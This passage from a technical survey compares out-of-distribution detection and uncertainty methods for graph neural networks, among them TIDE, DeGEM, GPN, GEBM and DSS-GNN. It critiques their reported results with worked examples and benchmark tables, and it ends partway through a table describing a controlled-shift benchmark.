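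The second row shows that the regulariser can conflict with the rest of the method. Here Z contains only the label, which makes it the most compact representation that predicts perfectly. Yet the independence penalty is at its maximum, because the label and the account type together determine whether the account has many partners. A strong penalty would push Z to retain both properties in full.

If Z contains all the information about the class in the inputs, the feature and structure parts are both zero, and the equation is true without any assumption of independence. The equation is therefore least reliable when Z is incomplete, which is when the other two networks have something left to learn. TIDE never calculates the sum, so this flaw doesn't stop it from working as a detector, but the flaw does weaken the claim that the three networks isolate three separate kinds of information.

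The side networks also learn to predict the class directly, not just the part of it that Z misses. If V and Z can each predict a topic, they must share information about it, so the second regulariser conflicts with accurate prediction. The results are consistent with this. On Cora with altered features, AUROC fell from 97.9% at a regulariser weight of 0.01 to 78.5% at 0.1 and 47.8% at 1. At a weight of 1, classification accuracy also fell, from 78% to 24%.

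### Where TIDE's improvement comes from

Wang and colleagues added TIDE's components to GNNSafe one at a time. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the shifts they tested on each network.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitch | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | 50.5 | 60.9 | 37.7 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| With the bottleneck | 22.2 | 37.4 | 16.9 | 67.3 | 84.9 |
| With the independence regulariser as well | 21.6 | 32.6 | 14.4 | 49.9 | 83.9 |
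| Full TIDE | 20.1 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 46.6 | 83.7 |

These figures are the share of OOD nodes that the detector accepts when it keeps 95% of ID nodes. The paper's text describes the version of FPR95 that treats OOD nodes as positives, but its results fit only the version that treats ID nodes as positives. On PubMed, a detector with an AUROC near 50% has an average precision of 4.8%. For random scores, average precision equals the share of test nodes that are positives, so only about 5% of the test nodes should be positives. At least half of the test nodes are OOD, because the OOD graph is as large as the whole ID graph, so the positives must be the ID nodes.

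The last row adds the penalty on shared information, which is the only way the feature and structure networks can influence the joint encoder. These networks account for at most 3.3 percentage points of the improvement, and only 0.2 on arXiv. Most of the improvement comes from the bottleneck, except on Twitch, where the independence regulariser contributes slightly more than the bottleneck. That regulariser trains Z to reconstruct the features, so the gain on Twitch may only mean that Z retains more information about each user.

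The average for Twitch also combines opposite results. The last step reduced the share of accepted users from 91% to 52% for the French network but increased it from 40% to 70% for the Russian one. The standard deviation over three runs was as high as 40 points.

The paper explains the bottleneck's benefit with a theorem that the bottleneck makes a GNN more confident about ID nodes than standard training does, but the proof has a gap. The uncertainty about the class that remains once Z is known is H(Y) − I(Z;Y), where H(Y) is the initial uncertainty, and standard training already maximises I(Z;Y). With unlimited data, an extra penalty can't reduce this uncertainty further. The bottleneck might still help when labels are scarce, by limiting overfitting.

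The experiments don't show that stronger compression is better either. On Twitch, increasing β a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, raised FPR95 only from 46.6% to 48.9%.

### Could the discarded networks diagnose a shift?

Wang and colleagues plotted the representations of all three networks on Cora after replacing its links with random ones. The original and altered graphs overlapped in the feature network but were clearly separate in the structure network. This suggests that a detector could diagnose a shift simply by keeping both side networks and checking which one's representations change.

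The overlap in the feature network is guaranteed, because the two graphs contain the same papers with the same words and this network never receives the links. Likewise, the structure network can't respond to a change that affects only features. These guarantees are useful, but they are not enough to identify every shift. In the earlier citation example, the two networks could respond as follows:

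| Change | Feature network | Structure network |
|---|---|---|
| Authors on each topic use different words | Can respond | No response |
| Papers cite fewer others | No response | Can respond |
| Authors stop favouring their own topic but cite as much as before | No response | Little or no response |
| Topic 1 grows to 70% of papers | Can respond | Can respond |
| The same texts and links remain, but texts move to different papers | No response overall | No response |

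The third row shows a serious blind spot. When every node has the same input feature, a GCN's output for a node depends only on how many links that node has, how many its neighbours have, and so on, not on which topics the links connect. Wang and colleagues suggest richer inputs for future work, such as encodings of each node's position in the graph.

Even the clear separation on Cora may reflect only a drop in the number of links, which a simple count would detect without a neural network. The original graph has 10,556 entries in its edge list and the altered one has 6,696, so the average number of links per paper falls from 3.9 to 2.5.

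The fourth row is the earlier case, where label shift alone changes both word frequencies and link density, so a diagnosis based on the two side networks would need a separate estimate of the class proportions. Wang and colleagues don't test these networks as detectors, so we don't know how well the networks would identify the shift at a single node.

### DeGEM: separating the graph from the energy

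*Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeGEM, which is designed for graphs where linked nodes often differ. DeGEM first encodes features and links together, then uses a second network to learn which of the resulting representations are common. It therefore separates these two steps rather than separating features from links.

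Their starting point is that a classifier's energy score doesn't measure how common an input is. Suppose a GNN reduces each paper to one number h and uses h and −h as the logits for two topics. If h is near 3 or −3 for every training paper, their energies are about −3. A strange paper with h = 30 has an energy of −30, and this lower energy makes it appear more familiar than any training paper.

DeGEM instead learns an energy function f with probability density proportional to exp(−f(h)). The total probability has to be 1, so making some representations more probable makes others less so. The method has four steps:

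1. Train an encoder that combines a node's own features with those of nodes at several distances.
2. Generate artificial representations from the current energy function by repeatedly moving points towards lower energy and adding random noise.
3. Adjust the function to lower the energy of real representations and raise that of artificial ones. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the two groups have similar distributions.
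4. Use the energy of each test node as its OOD score, without averaging over neighbours.

Step 2 is practical because the method generates representations instead of nodes. Generating nodes would also require generating their links, which are discrete and depend on the rest of the graph. Unlike GOLD's synthetic outliers, which are meant to imitate OOD nodes, the artificial representations are meant to show where the energy function gives too much probability. If the sampling is too short to reach some distant region, training may do little to correct the energy there.

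The encoder gives separate weights to a node's own features and to the features of nodes at each distance from it. This helps when homophily is low. For example, if every citation links a paper on one of two topics to a paper on the other, a paper's direct neighbours are all on the other topic, but the papers two links away are on its own.

DeGEM trains its encoder partly on class labels and partly on a task that needs no labels. In the second task, the features are shuffled among the nodes while the links stay in place, and the model learns to distinguish the real graph from the shuffled one. Both graphs have the same features and links, so the model can tell them apart only by how the features and links are combined. The task therefore trains the encoder directly on the joint information that TIDE is meant to isolate.

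Chen, Luo and colleagues report that DeGEM improved average AUROC over earlier methods by 6.7% on high-homophily networks and 20.3% on low-homophily ones. Wang and colleagues later compared DeGEM with TIDE on the standard artificial shifts. The table uses the same version of FPR95 as before, in percent.

| Test | GNNSafe | TIDE | DeGEM | DeGEM with TIDE's training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
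| Cora, regenerated edges | 73.5 | 23.3 | 18.9 | 15.0 |
| CiteSeer, regenerated edges | 74.5 | 38.4 | 17.5 | 7.2 |
| PubMed, regenerated edges | 47.8 | 13.0 | 20.1 | 8.4 |
| Cora, interpolated features | 48.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| PubMed, interpolated features | 27.6 | 12.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Cora, held-out classes | 29.6 | 28.8 | 31.3 | 20.6 |

TIDE greatly improves on GNNSafe when edges or features change, but hardly at all for held-out classes on Cora. DeGEM, which never separates features from edges, does better than TIDE in four of the six tests. The ranking can also depend on the measure. For regenerated edges on Cora, DeGEM has the better FPR95, but TIDE has the better AUROC (95.2% against 92.0%).

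Combining the two methods gives the lowest FPR95 in every row, so each probably contributes something the other lacks. But high scores on these tests may not carry over to subtler changes. Cai and colleagues found that both detectors performed close to chance on artificial graphs where only the features or only the connections changed.

### UniGOD: different geometries for different shifts

In *Breaking One-Size-Fits-All*, Song, Shen and colleagues suggest that different shifts are easier to detect in different geometries. Their detector, UniGOD, represents nodes in flat space, on a sphere, and in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. They expect the sphere to help detect OOD nodes whose features resemble those of ID nodes, and hyperbolic space to help detect unusual connections.

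In each space, UniGOD measures the distance from a node to the nearest centre of a known class. It also runs the node through the network several times with random noise and measures how much the results vary. The score for each space is distance · (1 + α · variation), so with α = 1, a distance of 2 and a variation of 0.5 give a score of 3. The final score is a weighted average of the scores from the three spaces.

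The weights UniGOD gives its geometries depend only on how well each space separates the known classes in the ID data. They use no evidence about the OOD nodes, so they can't help diagnose the shift.

UniGOD's AUROC on Cora was 92.4% for altered links, compared with 82.1% for GNNSafe. For altered features it was 92.6% against 89.2%, and for held-out classes 94.1% against 92.4%. These results support the method as a whole more than they support the proposed match between shifts and geometries. The paper says UniGOD has the highest AUROC for every type of OOD data, but two older methods beat it on Cora's held-out classes.

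### Matching atoms and bonds in whole graphs

For whole graphs, it is possible to compare features and structure in separate terms of one distance. The Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance does this by matching the nodes of two graphs. Let π_ij be the weight that the matching gives to the pair of node i in the first graph and node j in the second. The distance is the smallest possible value of

(1 − α) · Σ π_ij · d(x_i, x′_j) + α · Σ π_ij π_kl · (A_ik − A′_jl)².

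The first sum measures how much the features of matched nodes differ. The second measures differences in structure, and is high when two nodes are linked in one graph but their counterparts in the other are not. The parameter α sets the weight of each sum.

Ethanol and dimethyl ether are a simple example. Ignoring hydrogen, both are chains of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, but the oxygen is at the end in ethanol and in the middle in the ether. With a feature cost of 1 for each mismatched atom and equal weights for all atoms, the two best candidates are:

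| Matching | Feature cost | Structure cost | Total at α = 0.5 | Total at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon to carbon, oxygen to oxygen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Each atom to the one in the same position | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The molecules contain the same atoms, and their chains have the same shape, so comparing atoms and bonds separately would show no difference. The fused distance detects one because it uses the same matching to compare both.

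The example also shows why the two terms can't be used to identify what changed. For the same molecules, the whole distance comes from the structure term at α = 0.5 and from the feature term at α = 0.7.

*Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure in PGR-MOOD, which is based on a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into realistic examples step by step. PGR-MOOD generates prototype molecules that are close to the ID data and far from artificial OOD examples, then flags test molecules that match none of the prototypes closely. A simpler approach is to have the model reconstruct each test molecule and flag those it reconstructs badly, but reconstructions tend to follow the input, so the model may also reconstruct an OOD molecule well.

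### Separating changes by their relevance to the class

*Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) separates patterns that distinguish the known classes from patterns that all ID graphs share. "Disentangled" in its title refers to this separation, not to separating features from links. The method takes a GNN already trained on other tasks and keeps its weights fixed. Two small networks then reweight each graph's links, one to emphasise class-specific patterns and the other to emphasise shared ones. Both networks use node representations that mix features and structure.

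The detector measures how far each version of the graph is from the typical ID representation, adjusting for how much ID graphs vary in each direction. It then adds the inverses of the two squared distances, and a low total indicates an OOD graph. A graph can therefore score as familiar if one version is close to typical, even when the other is very far from it. With equal weights, a graph with squared distances of 50 and 50 scores 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.040, while a graph with 20 and 500 scores 1/20 + 1/500 = 0.052, so the second looks more familiar. The method still improved AUROC by an average of 3.6% relative to the best earlier detector over ten data sets.

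*GDDA* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) separates relevant from irrelevant changes so that it can reject unseen classes while accepting known classes from new domains. In the coloured digits example described earlier, a detector trained on red and yellow 2s and 6s should accept a green 6 but reject a green 8.

The method first splits each graph's representation into a semantic part, which should determine the class, and a style part. To encourage this split, it replaces the style part with random values and trains the classifier to make the same prediction as before. A diffusion model then produces new versions of each part:

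- **Pseudo-ID graphs** combine a familiar semantic part with a new style.
- **Pseudo-OOD graphs** combine a new semantic part with a new style.

Finally, GDDA trains its classifier to give low energy to the pseudo-ID examples and high energy to the pseudo-OOD ones. Since both groups have new styles, an unfamiliar style alone is not a reason to reject a graph.

The split depends on the training data showing which properties vary within a class. If every 2 in the training data were red and every 6 yellow, colour would predict the class as well as shape does. GDDA could then treat colour as semantic and reject a green 6.

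| AUROC in percent | Coloured digits | Sentences as graphs | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.5 | 52.8 | 49.3 |
| GDDA | 78.0 | 54.7 | 56.0 |

The improvements over the plain energy score are small, and the result for molecules has a standard deviation of six points. Even on the coloured digits, GDDA had an FPR95 of 79%, and on the other two data sets it ranked unseen classes only slightly better than chance.

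## Which uncertainty estimates respond to which shift?

In a citation network, a paper with a garbled abstract might be linked only to ordinary papers on one topic. The citations make its topic fairly clear, so a classifier can be confident, but a detector should probably flag the text. Another paper might have an ordinary abstract but only garbled neighbours. A single uncertainty estimate can't distinguish these two cases, so some methods estimate uncertainty from the features and from the neighbourhood separately.

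### Three axioms

Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, propose three axioms for uncertainty on graphs with high homophily:

1. Without links, a node's prediction should depend only on its own features, and less familiar features should make it more uncertain.
2. If a node's own features make its prediction more epistemically certain, its neighbours' predictions should become more epistemically certain too.
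3. If a node's neighbours are ambiguous, or point to different classes, its prediction should have more aleatoric uncertainty.

For the garbled paper, the axioms imply high uncertainty before we consider its neighbours and lower uncertainty afterwards.

The second axiom suits prediction better than detection because, like GNNSafe's averaging, it hides OOD nodes whose neighbours are in-distribution. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that neighbours can reasonably differ in uncertainty when homophily is low, but they leave that case out.

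The third axiom treats disagreement between neighbours as ambiguity that more data can't remove. But the neighbours may disagree because citation habits have changed since training, in which case labelled papers from the new network would help. Damke and Hüllermeier's GPN-LOP, a later variant of the Graph Posterior Network, therefore lets disagreement count as epistemic uncertainty. None of the axioms covers unusual changes in the links themselves, such as a sudden rise in their number.

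### How the Graph Posterior Network works

The Graph Posterior Network (GPN) estimates how much training evidence supports each class for each node:

1. A small neural network turns the node's own features into a short vector z.
2. For each class c, a normalising flow (a model that learns a probability density by reshaping a simple one) estimates p(z|c), the density of that class's training nodes around z.
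3. The node's pseudo-count for class c is β_c = N · p(z|c) · P(c), where N is a fixed budget of evidence. It works like a number of similar training examples.
4. Personalised PageRank averages the pseudo-counts over the graph. The weight of node u in node v's average is the probability that a random walk from v, which keeps restarting at v, is at u.
5. GPN adds 1 to each averaged pseudo-count and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

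A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over class probabilities. For two classes, parameters (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give an average prediction of 50/50, but only the second pair represents strong evidence that the true probabilities are near 50/50. GPN measures aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction and epistemic uncertainty by the total evidence, where less evidence means more uncertainty.

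Suppose four papers all cite each other, and the random walk restarts with probability 1/4 at each step. A paper's own pseudo-counts get a weight of 0.4, and each neighbour's get 0.2. An ordinary paper has pseudo-counts of 18 for its own topic (0 or 1) and 2 for the other, while a garbled paper has 0 for both.

| Paper | Its three neighbours | Evidence before propagation | Evidence after | Probability of topic 1 after |
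|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, topic 1 | Ordinary, topic 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.86 |
| Garbled | Ordinary, topic 1 | 0 | 12 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary, topic 1 | Garbled | 20 | 8 | 0.82 |
| Garbled | Garbled | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, topic 1 | Ordinary, topic 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.43 |

In the second row, the averaged pseudo-counts are 0.6 · 18 = 10.8 and 0.6 · 2 = 1.2. Adding 1 to each gives a probability of 11.8 / 14 = 0.84.

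Comparing the two evidence columns shows where the uncertainty comes from. Evidence that is low before propagation and higher afterwards means the paper's own features are unfamiliar, while evidence that falls during propagation means its neighbours are. In the last row, the evidence stays at 20 but the prediction becomes ambiguous because familiar papers support different classes.

A change in the number of links alone has little effect on the uncertainty estimate. The PageRank weights always add up to 1, so a hundred ordinary neighbours provide no more evidence than one. Label shift doesn't show up in the estimate either, because it doesn't change the density of any class.

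### GPN's results depend on when we measure the evidence

Stadler and colleagues tested GPN on held-out classes and on nodes whose features they replaced with noise, one node at a time. They used either random zeros and ones or Gaussian noise, which looks nothing like the word indicators in the original data. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| OOD nodes | Entropy of the prediction | Evidence before propagation | Evidence after propagation |
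|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML, held-out classes | 83.3 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| CoraML, zeros and ones | 58.0 | 89.5 | 55.2 |
| CoraML, Gaussian noise | 56.0 | 100.0 | 56.5 |
| Amazon Photos, held-out classes | 82.7 | 76.6 | 92.0 |
| Amazon Photos, zeros and ones | 56.3 | 75.2 | 60.5 |
| arXiv, held-out classes | 66.3 | 62.2 | 74.8 |
| arXiv, zeros and ones | 51.5 | 93.1 | 55.8 |

Evidence computed before propagation is best for detecting isolated feature changes, while evidence computed after propagation is best for detecting unseen classes, whose members often link to each other. A user therefore has to know which shift to expect or monitor both scores.

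Propagation makes the noisy nodes harder to detect, but it also helps GPN classify them. On CoraML, GPN correctly classified 82% of the nodes with Gaussian noise, compared with 18% for a GCN. The GCN's energy score had an AUROC of 0.3% for detecting these nodes, so it almost always ranked the noisy version of a node as more in-distribution than the original.

When Stadler and colleagues randomly changed edges, GPN's aleatoric uncertainty rose but its average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant, as in the last row of the citation example. GPN-LOP's epistemic uncertainty would be higher in that row because it mixes the Dirichlet distributions instead of adding up the pseudo-counts. The mixture gives a 40% chance that topic 1 is very likely and a 60% chance that topic 0 is. Both models give topic 1 a probability of 0.43, but a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, the entropy of the average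 prediction minus the average entropy, is 0.03 bits for GPN and 0.44 bits for GPN-LOP.

### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Vacuity and dissonance separate these two situations more directly. Suppose there are K classes, e_k is the evidence for class k, and S is the total evidence plus K. The belief in class k is b_k = e_k / S. Then

vacuity = K / S,

dissonance = Σ_k b_k · [Σ_{j≠k} b_j · Bal(j, k)] / [Σ_{j≠k} b_j],

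where Bal(j, k) = 1 − |b_j − b_k| / (b_j + b_k) is 1 when two beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. With two classes, dissonance is simply twice the smaller belief. After propagation, the garbled paper with garbled neighbours has a vacuity of 1 and a dissonance of 0. The ordinary paper with neighbours on the other topic has a vacuity of 0.09 and a dissonance of 0.76. Entropy is high for both, so it can't tell them apart.

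Vacuity is usually the better choice for unseen classes. It ranks nodes exactly as GPN's total evidence does, so the right-hand column above also gives its AUROC, which is higher than entropy's for held-out classes on all three networks. However, papers on a new topic that combines two known ones may get evidence for both, and would then have low vacuity and high dissonance, like a paper from a known class on the border between the two topics.

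Epistemic scores do less well in a broader comparison. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models on PubMed, all of which predict Dirichlet distributions. Epistemic uncertainty was the best score for detecting Gaussian noise in all nine models, random zeros and ones in four, and held-out classes in only three, all of them versions of GPN. One older model, S-BGCN-K, bases its evidence partly on how close a node is to labelled nodes in the graph. Its epistemic score had an AUROC of 100% for Gaussian noise, 50% for held-out classes and 29% for zeros and ones.

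### Does the evidence reflect what the model has learned?

Meneghini and colleagues show that epistemic uncertainty need not shrink as the training data grow in GPN and several of its successors. GPN's training loss rewards accurate predictions but also, with weight λ, rewards a spread-out Dirichlet. Their theorem implies that, even with unlimited data, the ideal parameters for a node are

α_c = 1 + p_c / λ,

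where p_c is the true probability of class c. The total evidence is therefore 1/λ, which is 10 if the developer sets λ to 0.1 and 100 if the developer sets it to 0.01. The amount of data doesn't appear in the formula.

As the artificial training graphs grew from 500 to 10,000 nodes, epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant for GPN and three of its successors (GPN-LOP, GPN-GD and CUQ-GNN). It fell for S-BGCN-K but remained substantial.

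The proposed alternative, a graph bootstrap ensemble, generates 25 versions of the graph by resampling the links, trains four GNNs on each, and measures how much the 100 models disagree. As the graphs grew, this disagreement fell by 94% with GCNs and 61% with graph attention networks on one type of graph.

This is a strong objection to reading GPN's evidence as an amount of knowledge, but a weaker one to using GPN as a detector, because a model can overstate every node's uncertainty by the same factor and still rank the nodes perfectly. The growth experiments don't test whether bootstrap ensembles are more uncertain about shifted nodes.

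### GEBM: combining three scales

Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, address the problem of choosing a score in advance. Their method, GEBM, works with an already trained GNN. It runs the GNN on the features with all links removed, then computes three energies from the resulting logits:

- **Independent energy** is the ordinary energy score of the node alone.
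- **Local energy** averages the logits over the neighbourhood first, then computes the energy of the average.
- **Group energy** computes each node's energy first, then averages the energies.

The order matters when neighbours' predictions differ. Suppose ordinary papers on the two topics have logits (6, 0) and (0, 6), garbled papers have (0, 0), and averaging gives equal weight to a paper's own value and the mean of its neighbours' values.

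| Paper | Neighbours | Independent | Local | Group | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary, same topic | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −4.9 |
| Garbled | Ordinary | −0.7 | −3.0 | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Ordinary | Garbled | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.3 | −2.5 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary, other topic | −6.0 | −3.7 | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| Garbled | Garbled | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.4 |

In the fourth row, opposing logits cancel to (3, 3), so only the local energy rises. The combined score is ln(e^I + e^L + e^G), where I, L and G are the three energies. It stays close to the highest of them, so a high energy at one scale is enough to raise it. The combined score doesn't show which scale raised it, but a user could keep the separate energies to find out.

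GEBM also corrects for the way energy can fall as representations move away from the training data. It fits a Gaussian to each class's representations and adds a penalty for distance from the class. The penalty grows with the square of distance, while logits grow only in proportion to distance, so the penalty outweighs the logits far from the data. In the earlier DeGEM example, if a class is centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the full penalty raises the energy of the strange paper (h = 30) from −30 to about 335.

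Fuchsgruber and colleagues removed the OOD nodes and their links during training. The table compares GEBM with GNNSafe by AUROC in percent.

| OOD nodes | CoraML, GNNSafe | CoraML, GEBM | Amazon Photo, GNNSafe | Amazon Photo, GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out classes | 91.6 | 91.6 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Features of random zeros and ones | 53.4 | 94.5 | 50.9 | 64.2 |
| Features of Gaussian noise | 35.3 | 86.4 | 46.4 | 92.4 |
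| Nodes with low homophily | 73.1 | 76.7 | 60.5 | 68.3 |

GEBM improves most under feature shift. It had the best average rank on every network tested, although GPN did better on Amazon Photo's held-out classes, at 87.3%. GEBM is less sensitive when the OOD nodes are those with low PageRank centrality. Fuchsgruber and colleagues argue that some competitors detect these nodes only because they use an averaging rule that favours nodes with many links.

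Their ablation gives the clearest evidence of which scale responds to which shift:

| AUROC in percent | Held-out classes | Gaussian noise | Low homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent energy | 79.2 | 99.7 | 63.9 |
| Local energy | 86.9 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| Group energy | 91.7 | 62.8 | 68.9 |
| All three | 89.7 | 89.8 | 73.1 |
| All three, without the Gaussian penalty | 90.1 | 1.4 | 71.1 |

A different scale works best for each shift, and the pattern matches the citation example. The combination is never the best in a column, so its advantage is that it covers shifts the user didn't anticipate. Nodes with low homophily may also have unusual features, so the last column doesn't test connections alone.

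### Ensembles, dropout and random anchors

An ensemble consists of several GNNs trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement is taken as epistemic uncertainty. If one model gives a topic a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the epistemic part is 0.53 bits. If both give 0.5, the average is the same but the epistemic part is zero. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one model several times with different parts randomly switched off.

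Disagreement between models is often a weak sign of unseen classes, because models with the same design and training data can make the same mistake. On CoraML's held-out classes, Stadler and colleagues found an AUROC of 74% for an ensemble's epistemic score and 72% for dropout's, compared with 83% for the energy of a single GCN. But on Amazon Photos, the ensemble did better than energy, with 89% against 80%.

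*Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues, 2024) presents G-ΔUQ, another way to get varied predictions from one model. For node classification, G-ΔUQ draws a random "anchor" c from a Gaussian fitted to the training features and replaces a node's features x with the pair (x − c, c). A feature of 8 becomes (3, 5) with an anchor of 5 and (6, 2) with an anchor of 2. Both pairs contain the same information, so an ideal model would give the same answer for each, and the variation in predictions over ten anchors indicates uncertainty. For whole graphs, the method can apply anchors to the final graph representation, so that only the last part of the model produces varying outputs.

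### The doubly-spectral stochastic expansion

A method from September 2026 represents uncertainty without running several models or sampling at random. Xu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, make every node's logits a function of one standard normal variable ω:

z(ω) = Z₀ + Z₁ · ω + Z₂ · (ω² − 1)/√2 + …

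Z₀ holds the mean logits, and the other terms describe how the logits vary around that mean. Together, these terms form one of the two "spectra" in the name. The other is graph frequency, which describes how sharply values change between linked nodes. The network, DSS-GNN, learns filters that strengthen or weaken smooth and sharp patterns.

Suppose a paper has Z₀ = (2, 0) and Z₁ = (1, −1), with no further terms. DSS-GNN evaluates the logits at a few fixed values of ω. At ω = 1 and ω = −1 they are (3, −1) and (1, 1), so the probability of topic 1 is 0.98 and 0.50 respectively. The average probability is 0.74, whereas the mean logits would give 0.88. The OOD score is the energy of the mean logits, averaged over neighbours as in GNNSafe, so it does not depend on how much the logits vary with ω.

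The variation is hard to interpret as epistemic uncertainty. The training loss uses labels only for the mean logits and penalises the other terms, so it doesn't directly reward greater variation for unfamiliar nodes. All nodes also share the same ω, so the model can't represent independent uncertainty about two nodes. Using the mean logits instead of the averaged probabilities changed the predicted class for at most 0.21% of test nodes on any network.

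Xu and colleagues tested DSS-GNN alone and combined with a GCN (DSS-Hybrid). The table gives AUROC in percent on the benchmark from the GNNSafe paper. Only DSS-Hybrid and GNNSafe++ in the table train with outliers.

| OOD nodes | GPN | GEBM | GNNSafe | DSS-GNN | GNNSafe++ | DSS-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, regenerated edges | 77.5 | 61.1 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| Cora, interpolated features | 85.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 | 88.2 | 95.6 | 97.6 |
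| Cora, held-out classes | 90.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| Amazon-Photo, regenerated edges | 97.2 | 75.2 | 99.6 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Amazon-Photo, interpolated features | 87.9 | 86.5 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Amazon-Photo, held-out classes | 92.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Coauthor-CS, regenerated edges | 34.7 | 72.8 | 99.6 | 94.3 | >99.9 | >99.9 |
| Coauthor-CS, interpolated features | 72.6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 97.8 | >99.9 | >99.9 |
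| Coauthor-CS, held-out classes | 83.7 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 97.9 | 98.1 |

DSS-Hybrid clearly improves on GNNSafe++ on Cora, but the two perform almost equally on the other networks. Without a GCN or outliers, DSS-GNN beats GNNSafe in only one of the nine tests. The terms that represent variation don't explain the hybrid's improvement either, since in a separate ablation on Cora's regenerated edges, AUROC was 91.0% without them and between 90.8% and 91.2% with one to three of them.

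GEBM's results show why it is risky to generalize about which method suits which shift. It performed well on changed features in its own paper but poorly in Xu and colleagues' tests, although they checked their version closely against the official code. One likely reason is that interpolated features mix real ones and so lie between known classes, where a distance penalty has little effect. Regenerated edges also can't affect GEBM's initial logits, because it computes them without using edges.

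### Good rankings and accurate probabilities are different achievements

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident about 100 papers and gets 70 right, the gap is 0.20. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes, so it reflects both accuracy and calibration. Lower is better for both measures.

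A detector can rank nodes well without improving calibration. GEBM, for example, leaves the GNN's class probabilities unchanged. Ordinary class probabilities can't be calibrated on nodes from unseen classes, because every prediction is wrong, yet with seven known classes the highest probability can't be below 14%.

Label shift causes the opposite problem. A classifier that still assumes the source's class proportions becomes miscalibrated, although no individual paper is unfamiliar.

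G-ΔUQ improved calibration on a citation network where the test papers had different numbers of links than the training papers. Under covariate shift, ECE fell from 0.348 to 0.141 and accuracy rose from 47.0% to 51.8%. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards on source data had unpredictable effects. Spline calibration reduced ECE further to 0.098, but Dirichlet calibration raised it to 0.356.

Better calibration need not improve detection. For graphs made from digits in new colours, G-ΔUQ reduced ECE from 0.551 to 0.423, but the AUROC for detecting the shifted graphs rose only from 46.8% to 47.0%, still slightly below chance. Trivedi and colleagues used the highest class probability as the detection score, so a different score might have done better.

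Similarly, DSS-GNN had the better Brier score on 13 of 14 networks, while DSS-Hybrid was the better detector in 10 of 11 tests. On Twitch, DSS-GNN classified 68% of ID users correctly, but its energy score had an AUROC of only 52% for detecting users from other regions. The Brier scores come from ordinary test nodes, so they aren't evidence of calibration under shift. Some of the improvement in Brier score also comes from higher accuracy. On CiteSeer, adding the variation terms lowered the Brier score from 0.427 to 0.308 but also raised accuracy from 65% to 80%.

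A model can learn from a shift directly if labels for new nodes arrive after it has made its predictions. Xu, Mateos Buckstein and Lu (2026), in *Online Bayesian Node Classification on Inductive Graphs under Distribution Shift*, keep a GNN's encoder fixed and represent the weights of its last layer with Gaussian distributions. They update these distributions after each batch of labelled nodes and reduce the influence of older batches. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a batch from ten steps earlier has a weight of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

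The method had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on all five networks tested, and beat the strongest alternative on Cora by up to 17 percentage points. But the Cora model started with only 135 labelled papers, chosen to match the class proportions, and then received labels for many of the other 2,573, so much of the improvement may come from the extra labels rather than better handling of shift.

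## Do detectors respond to one shift when the others are held fixed?

Most tests of graph detectors change several things at once. For example, regenerating the links in the Cora citation network reduced their number by over a third, so a detector might flag the altered papers just because they have fewer citations. The survey by Cai and colleagues includes a benchmark that avoids such side effects. Detectors that do well on standard tests performed at chance on three of its four shifts and only slightly better than chance on the fourth.

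### Four controlled changes

The benchmark uses the 1,200-node CSBM graphs described at the start, at three levels of homophily. Each node has 16 features:

x = 3e + r · v + noise.

The direction e depends on the node's class. The hidden "role" r is +1 or −1 at random and moves the features slightly along another direction, v. The noise has a variance of 1 in every direction except u₁, where it is 4. Neither u₁ nor v carries any information about the class.

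Cai and colleagues pick half of the test graph's nodes at random, call them OOD, and apply one of these changes at its strongest setting:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The direction with the most noise rotates by 45°, from u₁ towards a second irrelevant direction | All links, the length of each feature vector, and the probability of each class given a node's features |
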